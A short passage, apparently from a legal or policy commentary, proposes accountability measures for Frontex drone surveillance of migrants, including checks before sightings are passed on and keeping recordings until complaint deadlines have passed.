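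The duty to check for written return orders comes from rules about return flights, so it doesn't automatically apply to aerial surveillance, but a similar check would make sense there. For example, before passing on the position of people on land, a drone operator could ask whether the patrol will register them and let them apply for asylum. At sea, where a delay could drown someone, the operator would have to report the boat first and then keep the camera on it.

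Every Frontex joint operation already has a written plan that binds the agency and the host country and describes who is responsible for what. The plan could name the person who decides whether a sighting leads to action, and require Frontex to keep the video and messages until the deadline for claims has passed. The Syrian family waited almost four years for an answer to their complaint, so keeping the recordings for only a few weeks would be of little use.
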